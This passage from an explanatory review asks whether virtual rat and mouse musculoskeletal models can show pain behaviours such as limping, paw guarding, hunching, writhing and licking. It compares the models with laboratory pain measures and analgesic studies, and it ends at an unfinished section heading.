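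The muscles are good enough for walking gaits. According to Bhattasali and colleagues, Ramalingasetty and others reported in 2024 that they had added reflex circuits and feedback from muscles, tendons and skin. The resulting mouse could trot, but only at fixed speeds. Getting one version to change speed or switch gait remained unsolved.

### Better forelimbs, and a test against real muscles

Two mouse forelimb models from 2025 add some of the missing shoulder muscles. Gilmer and colleagues modelled the upper part of the limb, taking its anatomy from light-sheet microscopy, which images tissue in thin optical slices. They predicted muscle activity during reaching using optimal control, a method that searches for the commands that best achieve a goal. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues, 2025) used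 the same anatomy in a MuJoCo model and trained its controller on graphics processors, which can run thousands of copies of the limb at once.

Leonardis and colleagues' limb has nine Hill-type muscles, including the latissimus (which runs from the back to the upper arm), part of the pectoral muscle of the chest, and three parts of the deltoid. The nine muscles drive four degrees of freedom, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. The wrist and fingers do not move, and the model has no body beyond the shoulder.

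The model reproduced a mouse's reach for a water droplet with an average error of less than a millimetre. Muscle activity was harder to predict. Leonardis and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the biceps and triceps and analysed 46 reaches by one mouse. They forecast each muscle's activity by finding moments when the joint angles and simulated muscle activity had followed a similar course, then averaging what the real muscle did next. The rank correlation between forecast and recording, where 1 means the two rise and fall in exactly the same order, was 0.70 for the triceps and 0.33 for the biceps.

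Even the triceps result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecast used the joint angles as well as the simulated muscles and could succeed even if the simulated muscles were wrong. Every reach also went to the same place, which makes the next moment easier to predict. Leonardis and colleagues suggest the simulated biceps works too hard because the model's shoulder is immobile. The joint does rotate, so they presumably mean it can't shift position as a live mouse's shoulder does.

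Leonardis and colleagues also tried penalising large muscle commands. This made the muscle activity less jittery, but they contradict themselves on whether it became more realistic. They report a better fit for the biceps in their results section but a larger error in their discussion.

### The next mouse

Whole-body virtual rodents with a full set of muscles are rare, mainly because they take a lot of work to build. Zhang and colleagues point out that a modeller has to find where each muscle attaches and then tune its force settings, which are hard to measure. Their own collection therefore pairs a complete torque-driven rat with a muscle-driven mouse arm.

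In *Mus siliconus*, a position paper from September 2026, Oota, Yokota and Mori propose a way to collect the missing anatomy. They would combine X-ray scans of the bones, colour images of the soft tissue in sections about 25 micrometres apart, and images of mice whose tendons fluoresce. Aligning these in one three-dimensional map should show where muscles and tendons attach, including some places for which Ramalingasetty and colleagues had no data. The plan also includes a sense of touch and simulated neurons. The virtual body is still a proposal, and Rat v2 is the more immediately useful rodent model from 2026.

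The table below shows what each body can move. "Absent" means the model has no such part that can move separately, and "passive" means the part has joints but no actuator or muscle of its own.

| Body part | Virtual rodent and Rat v2 | Whole-body mouse | Mouse forelimb (Leonardis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw | Torque-driven | Absent | Absent |
| Ears, eyelids and whiskers | Absent | Absent | Absent |
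| Tongue | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Head and neck | Torque-driven; tendons couple the neck joints | Passive | Absent |
| Shoulder | Torque-driven | Muscle-driven, with major muscles missing | Muscle-driven |
| Elbow | Torque-driven | Muscle-driven | Muscle-driven |
| Wrist | Torque-driven | Muscle-driven | Absent |
| Upper back, at the ribs | No actuator | Passive | Absent |
| Lower back | Torque-driven; tendons couple the joints | Passive | Absent |
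| Abdominal wall | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Hip, knee and ankle | Torque-driven | Muscle-driven | Absent |
| Tail | Torque-driven; tendons couple the joints | Passive | Absent |

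## Guarding and limping

The virtual rat and mouse move their legs better than their other body parts, so guarding a paw and limping are the pain behaviours they are most likely to be able to express. Both are also easy to compare with the behaviour of real animals, because pain laboratories already measure them as forces, times and positions, most of which a physics engine calculates anyway.

### How laboratories measure a sore leg

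The simplest way to measure guarding and limping is to watch the animal. *Sensory and sympathetic nerve fibers undergo sprouting and neuroma formation*, a study of arthritic mice, defines guarding as the time an animal holds a hind paw off the floor while it isn't walking. Two seconds or more of this in a two-minute observation suggests pain. The study also scores walking from 5 for normal use down to 0, with 3 for a pronounced limp.

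Other methods measure how the animal distributes its weight. In an incapacitance test, a rat sits in a sloping holder with each hind paw on its own force sensor, and the experimenter compares the two readings. Deuis and colleagues point out that the test works only when the injury is on one side, and that mice rarely hold the right position. Newer devices measure the load under all four paws while the animal moves freely, but they give no information about its gait.

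Gait systems film the paws from below. In one called CatWalk, light travels inside a glass floor and escapes only where a paw presses on it, so each footprint glows, more brightly under greater pressure. The software calculates the print area, the stance time (how long the paw stays on the floor), the swing time (how long it spends in the air) and the swing speed. Another system, DigiGait, films the animal on a transparent treadmill and can't measure pressure.

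Changes in some of these measures can cancel each other out. *Translational evaluation of gait behavior in rodent models of arthritic disorders* describes mice with one inflamed ankle. The sore paw left a smaller print than the healthy one, spent less time on the floor and swung forward more slowly, but stride length did not change. If a swing takes 25 percent longer at 20 percent lower speed, the paw travels as far as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so an observer who measured only stride length would miss the limp.

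Measuring the fastest responses requires a high-speed camera. Jones, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-vision approach for automated pain measurement at millisecond timescales*, touched the hind paws of mice with a cotton swab, a brush or a pin and filmed the responses at 2,000 frames per second. Their software splits each response at the paw's first peak in height. They assume that movement before the peak is a reflex and that movement after it requires some conscious perception, which video cannot confirm. After the peak, the software classes rapid back-and-forth movement as shaking and any other time with the paw raised as guarding. A score built from these features separated painful touches from harmless ones with 83.5 percent accuracy.

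The score did not work in mice with inflamed, swollen paws. These mice tried not to move the paw at all, so the score, which rises with vigorous movement, stayed low. The software may therefore rate a mouse that guards its paw completely as less hurt than one that shakes it. Laboratories also use "guarding" for different behaviours: holding a paw up for seconds, pausing for a fraction of a second after a pinprick, or putting weight unevenly on the paws while walking. Anyone who claims that a virtual rat guards its paw should specify which behaviour they mean.

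### Limps that painkillers relieve

The best evidence that a limp can reflect pain comes from animals with inflamed joints. In *Gait Analysis in Rats with Single Joint Inflammation* (2012), Ängeby Möller, Kinert and colleagues injected irritants into one ankle or knee and let the rats cross an illuminated glass floor. A hind paw normally carried about 25 percent of the total load. In groups of ten rats, carrageenan, a seaweed extract that causes inflammation, reduced this share to 0.2 percent when injected into the ankle and 13.8 percent when injected into the knee.

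The load fell less when the same rats stood still. Human observers noticed the same difference in another group of 24 rats with inflamed ankles. Nine of them kept the paw off the floor for an entire crossing, but none kept it fully raised while standing in a box. A limp in a virtual rat should therefore be easier to detect when the rat is walking than when it is standing.

Ängeby Möller and colleagues summarise the limp in a "guarding index", the healthy hind paw's percentage of the total load minus the injured paw's. Uninjured rats score close to zero. The table shows the average index in rats with an inflamed ankle, at three doses of each of five painkillers.

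| Drug | No drug | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naproxen | 29.5 | 24.4 | 10.0 | −4.9 |
| Ibuprofen | 26.8 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Diclofenac | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Oxycodone | 18.9 | 21.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Paracetamol | 23.4 | 18.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 |

High doses of all five drugs removed most or all of the limp. Naproxen, ibuprofen and diclofenac also reduce inflammation, so they may have worked partly by making the ankle less swollen. Oxycodone is stronger evidence that the limp reflects pain, because it is an opioid and the rats received it two and a half hours after the carrageenan, only half an hour before they walked. Drowsiness might also lead rats to put the sore paw down, but it should slow them too, and Ängeby Möller and colleagues noticed a tendency towards faster walking after treatment.

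### Limps that painkillers leave alone

Nerve injuries give a different result. In *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking)*, Mogil, Graham and colleagues (2010) cut branches of the sciatic nerve in one hind leg of mice. The mice put less pressure on that paw, and it became very sensitive to touch. Morphine, gabapentin and a numbing cream each returned touch sensitivity to normal, but the same doses did not improve gait.

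Mogil and colleagues also compared the two measures in more than 120 mice from 22 strains. Touch sensitivity peaked on the fourth day and stayed at that level for four weeks, whereas gait was worst on the first day and then partly recovered. Strains that became more sensitive to touch did not limp more. The group suggests that the limp may have nothing to do with pain, since the operation also cuts nerve fibres that control the muscles of the paw and lower leg, and scar tissue can tether a nerve to the muscle beside it. The drug results make it hard to use the limp as a measure of pain, though they do not show that the mice were free of it.

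Gait can also stay normal when other tests suggest a problem. When Mogil and colleagues tied threads around the sciatic nerve instead of cutting it, the paw became sensitive to touch but the gait did not change. These mice lifted the sore paw less than once every two hours on average, no more often than mice given a sham operation. But in *Boldine Attenuates Mechanical Allodynia and Mitigates Transcriptomic Changes in a Mouse Model*, mice with the same type of injury put less weight on the leg for at least two weeks, as measured by a pressure device. Boldine reduced their touch sensitivity but did not significantly improve how they carried their weight.

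Pain and a mechanical problem can both contribute to the same limp. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Gait Assessment of Pain and Analgesics*, cut two branches of the sciatic nerve in 22 rats and gave them pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. The injured paw then spent less time in the air and more of each step on the ground, but its print area remained abnormal because the operation had left the paw permanently flexed, which a painkiller could not correct.

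The state of the joint is also a poor guide to pain behaviour. In *Refining the adjuvant-induced rat model of monoarthritis by optimizing the induction volume*, swelling in the rats' injected knees went down but their uneven weight bearing persisted. *Anxiety enhances pain in a model of osteoarthritis* reports that arthritic rats of an anxious strain had less cartilage damage than ordinary rats but showed more pain behaviour, and only the highest dose of morphine evened out their stance. The review *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* recommends treating gait as a measure of "function under pain", because weakness, sedation, anxiety and learned compensation all affect gait.

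### How far the load has to move

A simple calculation shows what a body has to do to spare one paw. Suppose a virtual rat's hind paws stand a distance *d* either side of the midline and together carry a load *W*. If the load acts midway between them, each paw carries half. Now let the load shift sideways by a distance *s* towards the healthy paw. The force *F* on the sore paw, acting at a distance 2*d* from the healthy one, has to balance the load, which is now only *d* − *s* away from it:

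*F* × 2*d* = *W*(*d* − *s*)

The sore paw's share of the hind load is therefore

*F/W* = (1 − *s/d*)/2

To cut the sore paw's share of the load from 50 to 20 percent, the rat has to shift the load toward the other paw by a distance *s* = 0.6*d*, where *d* is each paw's distance from the midline. If *d* is 15 millimetres, *s* is 9 millimetres. When *s* = *d*, the sore paw carries no load and the rat can lift it.

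Live animals shift their load by comparable amounts. *Thermal hyperalgesia and dynamic weight bearing share similar recovery dynamics* reports that mice with a cuff around one sciatic nerve put 34.6 percent of their hind load on that side after 12 days, which corresponds to *s* ≈ 0.31*d*. For the rats on the glass walkway, the guarding index equals 50 × *s/d* if the hind paws carry half the total load. A shift of 0.6*d* then gives an index of 30, close to the 29.5 that Ängeby Möller and colleagues measured in rats without naproxen. The comparison is rough because their index comes from the brightness of footprints in moving animals.

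A rat can do this without leaning. If the healthy paw stands a distance *a* from the midline and the sore paw a distance *b*, the sore paw's share is (*a* − *s*)/(*a* + *b*). With no shift, the sore paw carries 20 percent if the healthy paw is a quarter as far from the midline. Moving only the sore paw, to one and a half times its normal distance, lowers its share to 40 percent. Ängeby Möller and colleagues saw rats with inflamed knees place the affected paw further to the side, apparently to avoid bending the joint.

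A four-legged animal can also take weight off a sore paw without moving its centre of mass. Suppose each of a rat's paws carries 25 percent of its weight and the left hind paw is sore. The rat could take 15 points off that paw and off the right forepaw, and add 15 to each of the other two. The left hind paw would then carry 10 percent and the right hind paw 40, a guarding index of 30. The body stays balanced if the two forepaws are as far apart as the two hind paws. In this case *s* describes where the load on the hind pair acts, and the trunk does not move. The live rats moved most of the load to the other hind paw and a little to the forepaw on the injured side, so they probably combined this shift with a lean. An observer should measure the force under each paw, since posture alone could be misleading.

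### Trying it on the virtual rat and mouse

The virtual rat easily meets the first three conditions on the checklist. Each hind leg has its own actuators for the hip, knee, ankle and toes, so a controller can use the left and right legs differently. The lower back can also bend sideways to shift weight.

The joints should have enough range for a limp, which mostly involves shorter or lighter versions of normal steps. To hold a paw up, the animal has to fold its leg about as far as it does when swinging it forward, and keep it folded. The virtual rat lifts each hind paw whenever it walks. It also rears, which puts nearly all its weight on two legs, so one healthy hind leg should be strong enough when the other is raised and the forepaws share the load. However, Rat v2 bends its knees less than a live rat when it walks, so a controller might need separate training to raise the paw clearly off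 the floor.

The 2019 body's contact sensors are enough to measure stance and swing times, but they give the same reading for a paw carrying 5 percent of the load as for one carrying 40 percent. Only Rat v2's force sensors can distinguish the two. The choice of sensor affects the controller more than an observer, who can read the contact forces from the physics engine with either body.

The virtual rat could not show some finer signs. Ängeby Möller and colleagues give a standing rat one point if its toes don't spread and two if it curls the paw and touches the floor only lightly. Rat v2 has a single actuator for the toes of each hind paw, so it can curl them but not spread them. Print area is also of little use, because a rigid paw does not flatten under load. Timing is less of a problem. In *Chronic paternal morphine exposure increases sensitivity to morphine-derived pain relief*, high-speed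 films show that a typical rat responds to a pinprick by narrowing its eyes at about 42 milliseconds, shaking the paw at 70, sometimes jumping at 100, and guarding with its head turned towards the paw at 621. The virtual rat has no eyelids, but with a new command every 20 milliseconds it could attempt the rest in roughly the right order.

The whole-body mouse can probably limp too. It has muscles at the hip, knee and ankle, and a later version can trot, which involves supporting the body on one hind leg and the opposite foreleg. It is less certain whether the mouse can stand on three legs for long. It has no back muscles, so it would have to shift its weight with its hips or by placing its feet differently, and the missing shoulder muscles might prevent the forelegs from taking more load. A scripted trial would show whether each body can limp and stand on three legs.

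A simulation with correctly placed muscles may still be unable to produce a limp. In *Are mice good models for human neuromuscular disease?*, Hu, Charles and colleagues (2017) simulated walking with a mouse hindlimb that has 44 muscle-tendon units. They moved the leg using joint angles recorded from 16 healthy mice and calculated how far each muscle stretched. The leg took the same step whether every muscle was at 5 percent activation or full activation. The recorded angles determined its movement, so weakening a muscle couldn't have made the mouse limp.

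### Three causes of a simulated limp

A virtual rat might limp because its leg is mechanically faulty, because training has penalised its controller for putting weight on that leg, or because an emulated nervous system is responding to an injury, and all three limps could look the same on screen.

Mechanical faults are the best-studied cause of limping, mostly in human models. Van der Krogt, Delp and Schwartz (2012), in *How robust is human gait to muscle weakness?*, weakened the leg muscles of a simulated walker group by group. It could still walk normally with quite weak hip and knee extensors, because other muscles compensated, but its normal walk was much more sensitive to weakness in the calf muscles, the hip flexors and the muscles that steady the pelvis from the side. A damaged body can therefore walk without an obvious limp. Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting gait adaptations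 due to ankle plantarflexor muscle weakness and contracture*, let their simulated walker relearn its gait after each change. Severe calf weakness produced a slow walk on the heels, and severe shortening of the calf muscles produced a walk on the toes, although neither study's model contained anything like a pain signal.

Miller, Brandon and Deluzio (2013) simulated something closer to pain avoidance in *Predicting sagittal plane biomechanics that minimize the axial knee joint contact force during walking*. Their two-dimensional human model normally walked in the way that used the least energy. When it instead minimised the peak force in the knee, that force fell by 12 to 25 percent and energy use rose by 11 to 14 percent. The model used its calf muscles less and either kept its knee straighter or took shorter steps. Rats with inflamed knees also seem to avoid bending them, but the model had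 no injury and walked differently only because it was set to minimise knee force instead of energy use.

A penalty of this kind can even imitate the effect of a painkiller. Suppose training charges a controller *λ* times the sore paw's share of the hind load, plus *k*(*s/d*)² for the effort of leaning. The total cost is

*J* = *λ*(1 − *s/d*)/2 + *k*(*s/d*)²

which is lowest at *s/d* = *λ*/4*k*, as long as this is no more than 1. With *λ* = 2.4*k*, the rat shifts its load by 0.6*d* and leaves 20 percent on the sore paw. If the engineer halves *λ* and retrains the controller, the shift is 0.3*d* and the paw carries 35 percent. At *λ* = 0 the rat stands evenly. Someone who called *λ* "pain" and its reduction "analgesia" would get a neat dose-response curve from a model with no nociceptors.

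An emulated nervous system could produce a limp without any such penalty. Signals from simulated nociceptors would pass through circuits copied from an animal, which would change how the virtual body walked. Nobody had connected an emulated rodent brain to a body when Schons surveyed the field in October 2025. Experiments on live mice suggest that such a limp might not need an injured leg. When Jones and colleagues artificially activated amygdala neurons that had earlier responded to a pinprick, the mice spontaneously began guarding one hind paw. An emulation would also have to sustain the limp, since rats with surgically damaged knees still stood unevenly after 40 weeks in *Significant hindlimb static weight-bearing asymmetry persists for 40-weeks in a longitudinal study*.

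Four tests would help to identify the cause. The table assumes that nobody retrains the controller between tests.

| Test | Faulty leg | Penalised controller | Emulated response to injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send both legs the same scripted commands, with no controller | The legs move differently | The legs move alike | The legs move alike |
| Move the controller to an undamaged body | The limp disappears, unless the controller has learned to compensate | The limp stays | The limp stays while the injury signal continues |
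| Block the injury signal | The limp stays | The limp stays, unless the controller learned to use the signal | The limp fades, perhaps slowly |
| Send the signal from the other leg | The limp stays on the same side | The limp stays on the same side, unless training covered both legs | The limp changes sides |

The exceptions in the table matter because an engineer could train a controller to spare whichever leg sends an injury signal, and it would then behave like the emulation in all four tests. Telling the two apart requires checking where their connections came from. If the modeller copied them from an animal and never rewarded limping, a limp on the correct side would be a real prediction of the emulation. The limp could still come from a spinal reflex that involves no felt pain.

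A limp can also have more than one cause, as it does in rats with cut nerves. An emulated rat with a weak ankle and an active injury signal might limp because of both. Blocking the signal would then remove only part of the limp, and the rest would show how much the weak ankle contributes.

### Guarding an injury inside the body

Doctors also use "guarding" for the way a person with an inflamed organ may tense the abdominal muscles over it, making the belly feel hard to the touch. To show this, a virtual body needs muscles in the abdominal wall and a surface that gets firmer when they contract.

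Neither virtual rodent has these. A modeller could stiffen the rat's lower back without moving it by applying the paired springs that Bhattasali and colleagues designed. An observer who pushed the rat would feel more resistance, but its belly would be no harder. Simulated humans with trunk muscles could brace their spines similarly, also without a firmer belly.

Live rodents sometimes show abdominal pain in how they stand, and a virtual body could copy that more easily. *WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models*, a guide to measuring pain in rodents, notes that mice with severe abdominal inflammation shift weight onto their front paws. If the front and hind paws are 100 millimetres apart and carry equal weight, moving the centre of mass forward by 10 millimetres raises the front paws' share to 60 percent. The virtual rat could do this by repositioning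 its legs or leaning forward.

This sign is not very reliable even in live animals. The shift appeared only after injections of strong inflammatory agents. In mice with endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere in the abdomen, researchers have found it in one strain but not another. A virtual rat with an inflamed gut could stand evenly, as could many live mice.

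## Hunched posture, writhing and licking

Hunching, writhing and licking a paw depend on the trunk, belly and mouth, which engineers have simplified more than the legs. No existing virtual rodent has a tongue or a belly that can tighten, so it could show only part of each behaviour.

### How laboratories score a hunched back

Laboratory staff usually judge a hunched back by eye, as one item on a welfare sheet that also covers the animal's fur, eyes and activity. The points given for it vary widely between sheets. In *Voluntary wheel running behaviour as a tool to assess the severity*, a study of mice with pancreatic cancer, a hunched posture adds 3 points to a distress score that can reach 50. In *Transplanted human fecal microbiota enhanced Guillain Barré syndrome autoantibody responses*, a study of gut infection, it adds 9, and staff euthanise any mouse that scores 9.

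Some scales grade posture by itself. *Protected graft copolymer-formulated fibroblast growth factors mitigate the lethality of partial body* grades irradiated mice from 0 (normal) to 3 (very hunched), with separate scores for activity and eye closure. Other scales combine posture with movement. In *Inhibition of Mast Cell Degranulation Relieves Visceral Hypersensitivity Induced by Pancreatic Carcinoma*, a score of 2 means severe hunching, 3 means severe hunching with reduced movement, and 4 means no movement. On that scale, a virtual rat that stopped moving because its controller crashed could get the worst score even with a flat back. The grades are also described in words, so anyone scoring a virtual rat from its joint angles would have to choose the cut-offs.

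### Pain, sickness, cold and fear

Hunching is not specific to pain. *Salmonella Strain Specificity Determines Post-typhoid Central Nervous System Complications* uses a health scale for infected mice in which hunching first appears, with lethargy, in the second-worst grade. In the worst grade, the mouse is also cold to the touch. *Susceptibility rhythm to bacterial endotoxin in myeloid clock-knockout mice* lists hunching with ruffled fur and "slow motion" movements as a sign of endotoxic shock, caused by injecting a bacterial toxin. A chilled mouse may round its back and tuck in its feet to lose less heat, and a frightened one may freeze in a crouch. A mouse can also look hunched because its spine is curved. *Cardiac manifestations of Fabry disease in G3Stg/GlaKO and GlaKO mouse models* scores "hunched appearance or kyphosis" as one item, and kyphosis is a spinal curvature that can be permanent.

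The most useful evidence comes from sick mice on painkillers. In *Body temperature and mouse scoring systems as surrogate markers of death*, Mai, Sharma and colleagues (2018) punctured the gut of 40 mice to cause moderate or severe sepsis, and gave 18 others a sham operation. Every mouse received buprenorphine, an opioid, before surgery and every four hours afterwards, at the upper end of the recommended dose. Observers who didn't know which operation each mouse had scored posture from 0 (normal) to 3 (hunched, with little or no movement). The score distinguished severe from moderate sepsis, but was poor at distinguishing moderate sepsis from the sham operation.

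Hunching got worse with the disease despite regular doses of a strong painkiller, which suggests sickness was a major cause. Some pain may have remained, and cold may have contributed. The mice that died often had body temperatures below 30 °C in their last hours, although heating blankets warmed half of each cage.

With a live mouse, staff can check the other signs on the sheet for clues to the cause. A virtual rat has no fur that can stand on end, no eyelids and no body temperature, so an observer could judge only by its posture and activity.

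### Can the virtual rat hold a hunch?

A rodent hunches by bending the joints of its upper and lower back so that the spine curves upwards. Muscles in the belly and in front of the spine pull the ribs and pelvis towards each other, while muscles along the top of the back oppose this pull. A human model on SimTK, a website where researchers share biomechanical models, gives an idea of how many muscles are involved. It has 324 muscle-tendon units, including the rectus abdominis and obliques of the belly, the psoas in front of the spine, and the erector spinae and multifidus behind it.

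In the virtual rat, a single tendon arches and flattens the lower back. Bhattasali and colleagues note that torque control has no spring-like feedback, so the actuator applies the commanded torque whatever the joint's angle. The joints have passive stiffness, so under a constant torque the back should settle where the two balance, whereas freely turning joints would let it bend to its limit. Bhattasali and colleagues set the actuators' force ranges using the joints' stiffness and limits, which suggests that the rat can reach a strong arch and hold it.

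The hunch would be easier to disturb than one held by position control. If the passive stiffness is *k* and a push adds a torque *D*, the joint moves by *D*/*k*. Adding a position actuator with stiffness 4*k* would reduce this to *D*/(5*k*). A torque-driven rat could also resist the push, but only if its controller detected the movement and corrected it.

The virtual rat's hump would be shorter than a live rat's, because no actuator moves the part of the spine that carries the ribs. The controller also can't set which of the coupled lower-back joints bends most. The virtual rat can lower its head and draw in its feet, so a human scorer would probably still recognise the posture. Bhattasali and colleagues reversed the lower-back joints in Rat v2, so a command that hunched the 2019 body would probably hollow the back of the new one.

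### Can a mouse without back muscles hold one?

The whole-body mouse has enough joints to hunch, but no muscles on its spine. Ramalingasetty and colleagues let each of its six lower-back joints bend by 6° and each joint along the ribs by 5°. If all 13 rib-bearing vertebrae have the 5° range, the back can curve through about 100°. A back 50 millimetres long, bent evenly that far, would rise about 10 millimetres in the middle.

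The model includes the psoas, which in a live mouse runs from the lower spine to the thigh. But Ramalingasetty and colleagues transferred the hindlimb muscles only onto the bones of the pelvis and leg, so their psoas presumably moves the hip and not the back. The spinal joints are also slack within their range, because the springs that imitate ligaments resist movement only at the limits. When the simulated mouse stands normally, its back should sag to those limits.

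The legs might still be able to push the back into an arch. Suppose the trunk's weight *W* is spread evenly over a distance *ℓ* between the shoulders and hips, and each pair of feet carries half. The weight bends the middle of the back downwards with a moment of *Wℓ*/8. If the front feet stand a distance *d* behind the shoulders and the hind feet the same distance in front of the hips, the floor's push bends the back upwards with a moment of *Wd*/2. The upward moment is the larger one when

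*d > ℓ*/4

When the 50-millimetre back is bent by 100°, the shoulders and hips are about 44 millimetres apart, so the mouse would have to bring each pair of feet in by more than 11 millimetres. Every spinal joint would then press against its upward limit, and the ligament springs would hold it there. Real hunched mice also stand with their feet drawn in, so the posture would look right.

The hind legs are strong enough for this. With a 20-gram trunk, each hip needs a torque of about 0.5 newton-millimetres. The semimembranosus, which helps pull the thigh backwards, can produce 1.92 newtons, so a moment arm of 0.3 millimetres would be enough. The shoulders need a similar torque but have a much less complete set of muscles, so they are more likely to fail.

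The mouse may therefore be able to hunch without added actuators, though only a simulation could confirm it. Half an arch would be very hard to hold, because the slack joints would tend to collapse one way or the other. Lifting a sore paw could also make the back sag. An actuator on each spinal joint, or a tendon across several of them, would solve both problems. The neck has no muscles either, so an observer couldn't judge from a low head whether the mouse was hunching.

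### The acetic acid writhing test

A typical writhing test has four steps:

1. The experimenter gives some mice the drug under study, others a known painkiller, and a control group only the liquid used to carry the drug.
2. After 30 or 40 minutes, the experimenter injects acetic acid into each mouse's abdominal cavity. Common concentrations are 0.6 to 1 percent, at 10 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, so a 25-gram mouse receives a quarter of a millilitre.
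3. An observer counts each mouse's writhes for 10 to 20 minutes.
4. The researchers calculate the percentage inhibition, 100 × (*N*c − *N*t)/*N*c, where *N*c is the average count in the control group and *N*t the average in a treated group.

*An in vivo evaluation of anti-inflammatory, analgesic and anti-pyretic activities* used 3 percent acid, which is stronger than most. The control mice writhed 83 times on average, while mice given 100 milligrams of ibuprofen per kilogram writhed 23.5 times, a reduction of 72 percent. A drug could also reduce writhing by making mice drowsy or weakening their muscles, so a lower count doesn't prove that it relieves pain.

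Counts from different laboratories are hard to compare because the counting periods differ. In *Network analysis, in vivo, and in vitro experiments identified the mechanisms*, counting began at the injection and lasted 10 minutes. In *Integrated Phytochemical, Pharmacological, and In Silico Evaluation of the Methanolic Extract*, counting began five minutes after the injection and lasted 15 minutes.

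Definitions of a writhe vary. *Network analysis* defines it as a contraction of the abdominal muscles while the body and rear limbs lengthen. *Anti-inflammatory and analgesic activities of solvent fractions of the leaves* requires the abdomen and at least one hind limb to stretch, and *3-Aminothiophene-2-Acylhydrazones* requires the abdomen to contract while the hind limbs or all limbs stretch. If a mouse stretched its trunk and one hind leg, one laboratory might therefore count a writhe and another might not.

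### How much of a writhe a rigid trunk can show

When an animal writhes, it tightens its belly and moves its trunk and hind legs. The table shows which of these actions the two whole-body rodent models can produce.

| Part of the writhe | Virtual rat | Whole-body mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal wall contracts | No | No |
| Trunk straightens or hollows | Yes, in the lower back | Only if the legs or gravity move it |
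| Trunk twists | Yes, in the lower back | No, because the spinal joints don't twist |
| Hind legs stretch | Yes | Yes |

A trunk made of rigid segments can get longer only by straightening a bend, and the gain is small. In the rats that Merel and colleagues measured, the distance along the back from the chest region to the pelvis averaged 68 millimetres. Even if that whole length curved through 60°, straightening it would move the two ends only about 3 millimetres further apart. That is less than the median error of about 5 millimetres when Zhang and colleagues fitted the virtual rat to recordings of live rats.

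The hind legs contribute far more. The rats' thighs averaged about 34 millimetres and their shins about 39. If the knee opens from 60° to 150°, the ankle moves about 34 millimetres further from the hip. A scripted writhe in the virtual rat would therefore be mainly a leg stretch, with slight hollowing or twisting of the lower back.

An observer who required only stretching might count this as a writhe, but one who looked for the belly to contract should reject it and could reasonably call it an ordinary stretch, like one a healthy rat makes after a nap. Repetition would help to distinguish a writhe from a stretch, because a mouse injected with acid writhes dozens of times in a few minutes.

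### What a soft belly would need

To show the whole movement, a virtual rodent needs an abdominal wall that changes shape. MuJoCo has a deformable element called a "flex", with settings for elasticity and contact. A modeller could build the wall from a flex and attach its edges to the lowest ribs, the spine and the pelvis.

The wall also needs muscles that pull within it. In a live animal, one pair runs the length of the belly, others run diagonally, and the innermost layer wraps around the belly. The abdominal muscles in the human model on SimTK pull between rigid segments. Similar muscles would help a virtual mouse bend its back but would not narrow its waist. For that, a modeller would have to attach the muscles to points on the deformable wall.

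The contents of the belly also matter, because they are mostly liquid and soft tissue and barely compress. They keep the belly from caving in when its wall tightens, as a hollow one would. If the belly were a cylinder of radius *R* and length *L*, its volume would be π*R*²*L*, so tightening the wall until the belly was 10 percent narrower would make it 23 percent longer (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23). In a real animal the ribs and pelvis limit this lengthening, so some of the contents bulge elsewhere or push against the diaphragm.

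Finally, a modeller who adds soft organs to the virtual rat has to avoid counting their mass twice. In the rats that Merel and colleagues dissected, the intestines and stomach averaged 27 grams and the liver 21.5 grams. The virtual rat's rigid trunk already includes this mass, so the modeller would have to remove about 48 grams from the trunk.

The mouse that Oota and colleagues propose would supply some of the missing anatomy, since their tissue sections should show the shape of the abdominal muscles. However, their plan converts the images into bones, joints, muscle paths and tendons, with no mention of a deformable belly, which would also allow a virtual animal to show abdominal guarding.

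### Licking, flinching and the formalin test

In the formalin test, an experimenter injects a small amount of dilute formalin (formaldehyde dissolved in water) under the skin of a hind paw. The animal repeatedly licks, flinches and shakes the paw in the two phases that Yam and colleagues describe, with a quiet gap of about ten minutes between them. Observers usually time the licking and biting, count the flinches, or do both.

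In the first phase, formaldehyde activates nociceptors directly. The second phase depends largely on inflammation in the paw and on spinal neurons that have become more responsive. Morphine reduces both phases, while anti-inflammatory drugs mainly reduce the second.

The quiet gap between the phases would be a useful test of an emulation. If a modeller switched on an injury signal for an hour, the emulation would probably produce one long bout of paw-directed behaviour. A pause followed by a second bout would be more impressive, as long as the modeller had not built that pattern into the signal.

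Flinching and shaking need only a leg. If the virtual rat shook a paw ten times per second, its controller could send five commands during each cycle. The mouse's hindlimb muscles could also shake a paw at that rate, but they wouldn't have time to relax fully between contractions, so the movement would be smaller.

The virtual rat cannot lick because it has no tongue. It can probably bring its mouth to its paw, since it can bend its neck and lower back, lift a hind leg and open its jaw. It might also be able to bite the paw, which observers often include when they time licking. But biting requires the physics engine to detect contact between the jaw and the paw, which Zhang and colleagues' version does not do.

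The whole-body mouse is even more limited, because it has no muscles to close its jaw or turn its head towards a paw. Ramalingasetty and colleagues count the head as one bone, but their list of joints includes a lower jaw that opens by up to 30°, so the jaw is better described as passive than as absent.

A missing tongue can change a pain score considerably. One widely used scale for rats in the formalin test gives each second a weight of 0 if the paw bears weight normally, 1 if it rests lightly on the floor, 2 if the rat holds it up, and 3 if the rat licks, bites or shakes it. The score is the average weight. Suppose that in five minutes a live rat spends 30 seconds standing normally, 60 resting the paw lightly, 90 holding it up and 120 licking it. It scores

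(60 × 1 + 90 × 2 + 120 × 3)/300 = 2.0

If a virtual rat made the same movements without a tongue, an observer might record the 120 seconds as holding the paw up, and the score would fall to 1.6. If the observer recorded the movements as ordinary grooming, the score would fall to 0.8. The commands to the rest of the body would be the same in all three cases.

### How people and software could get it wrong

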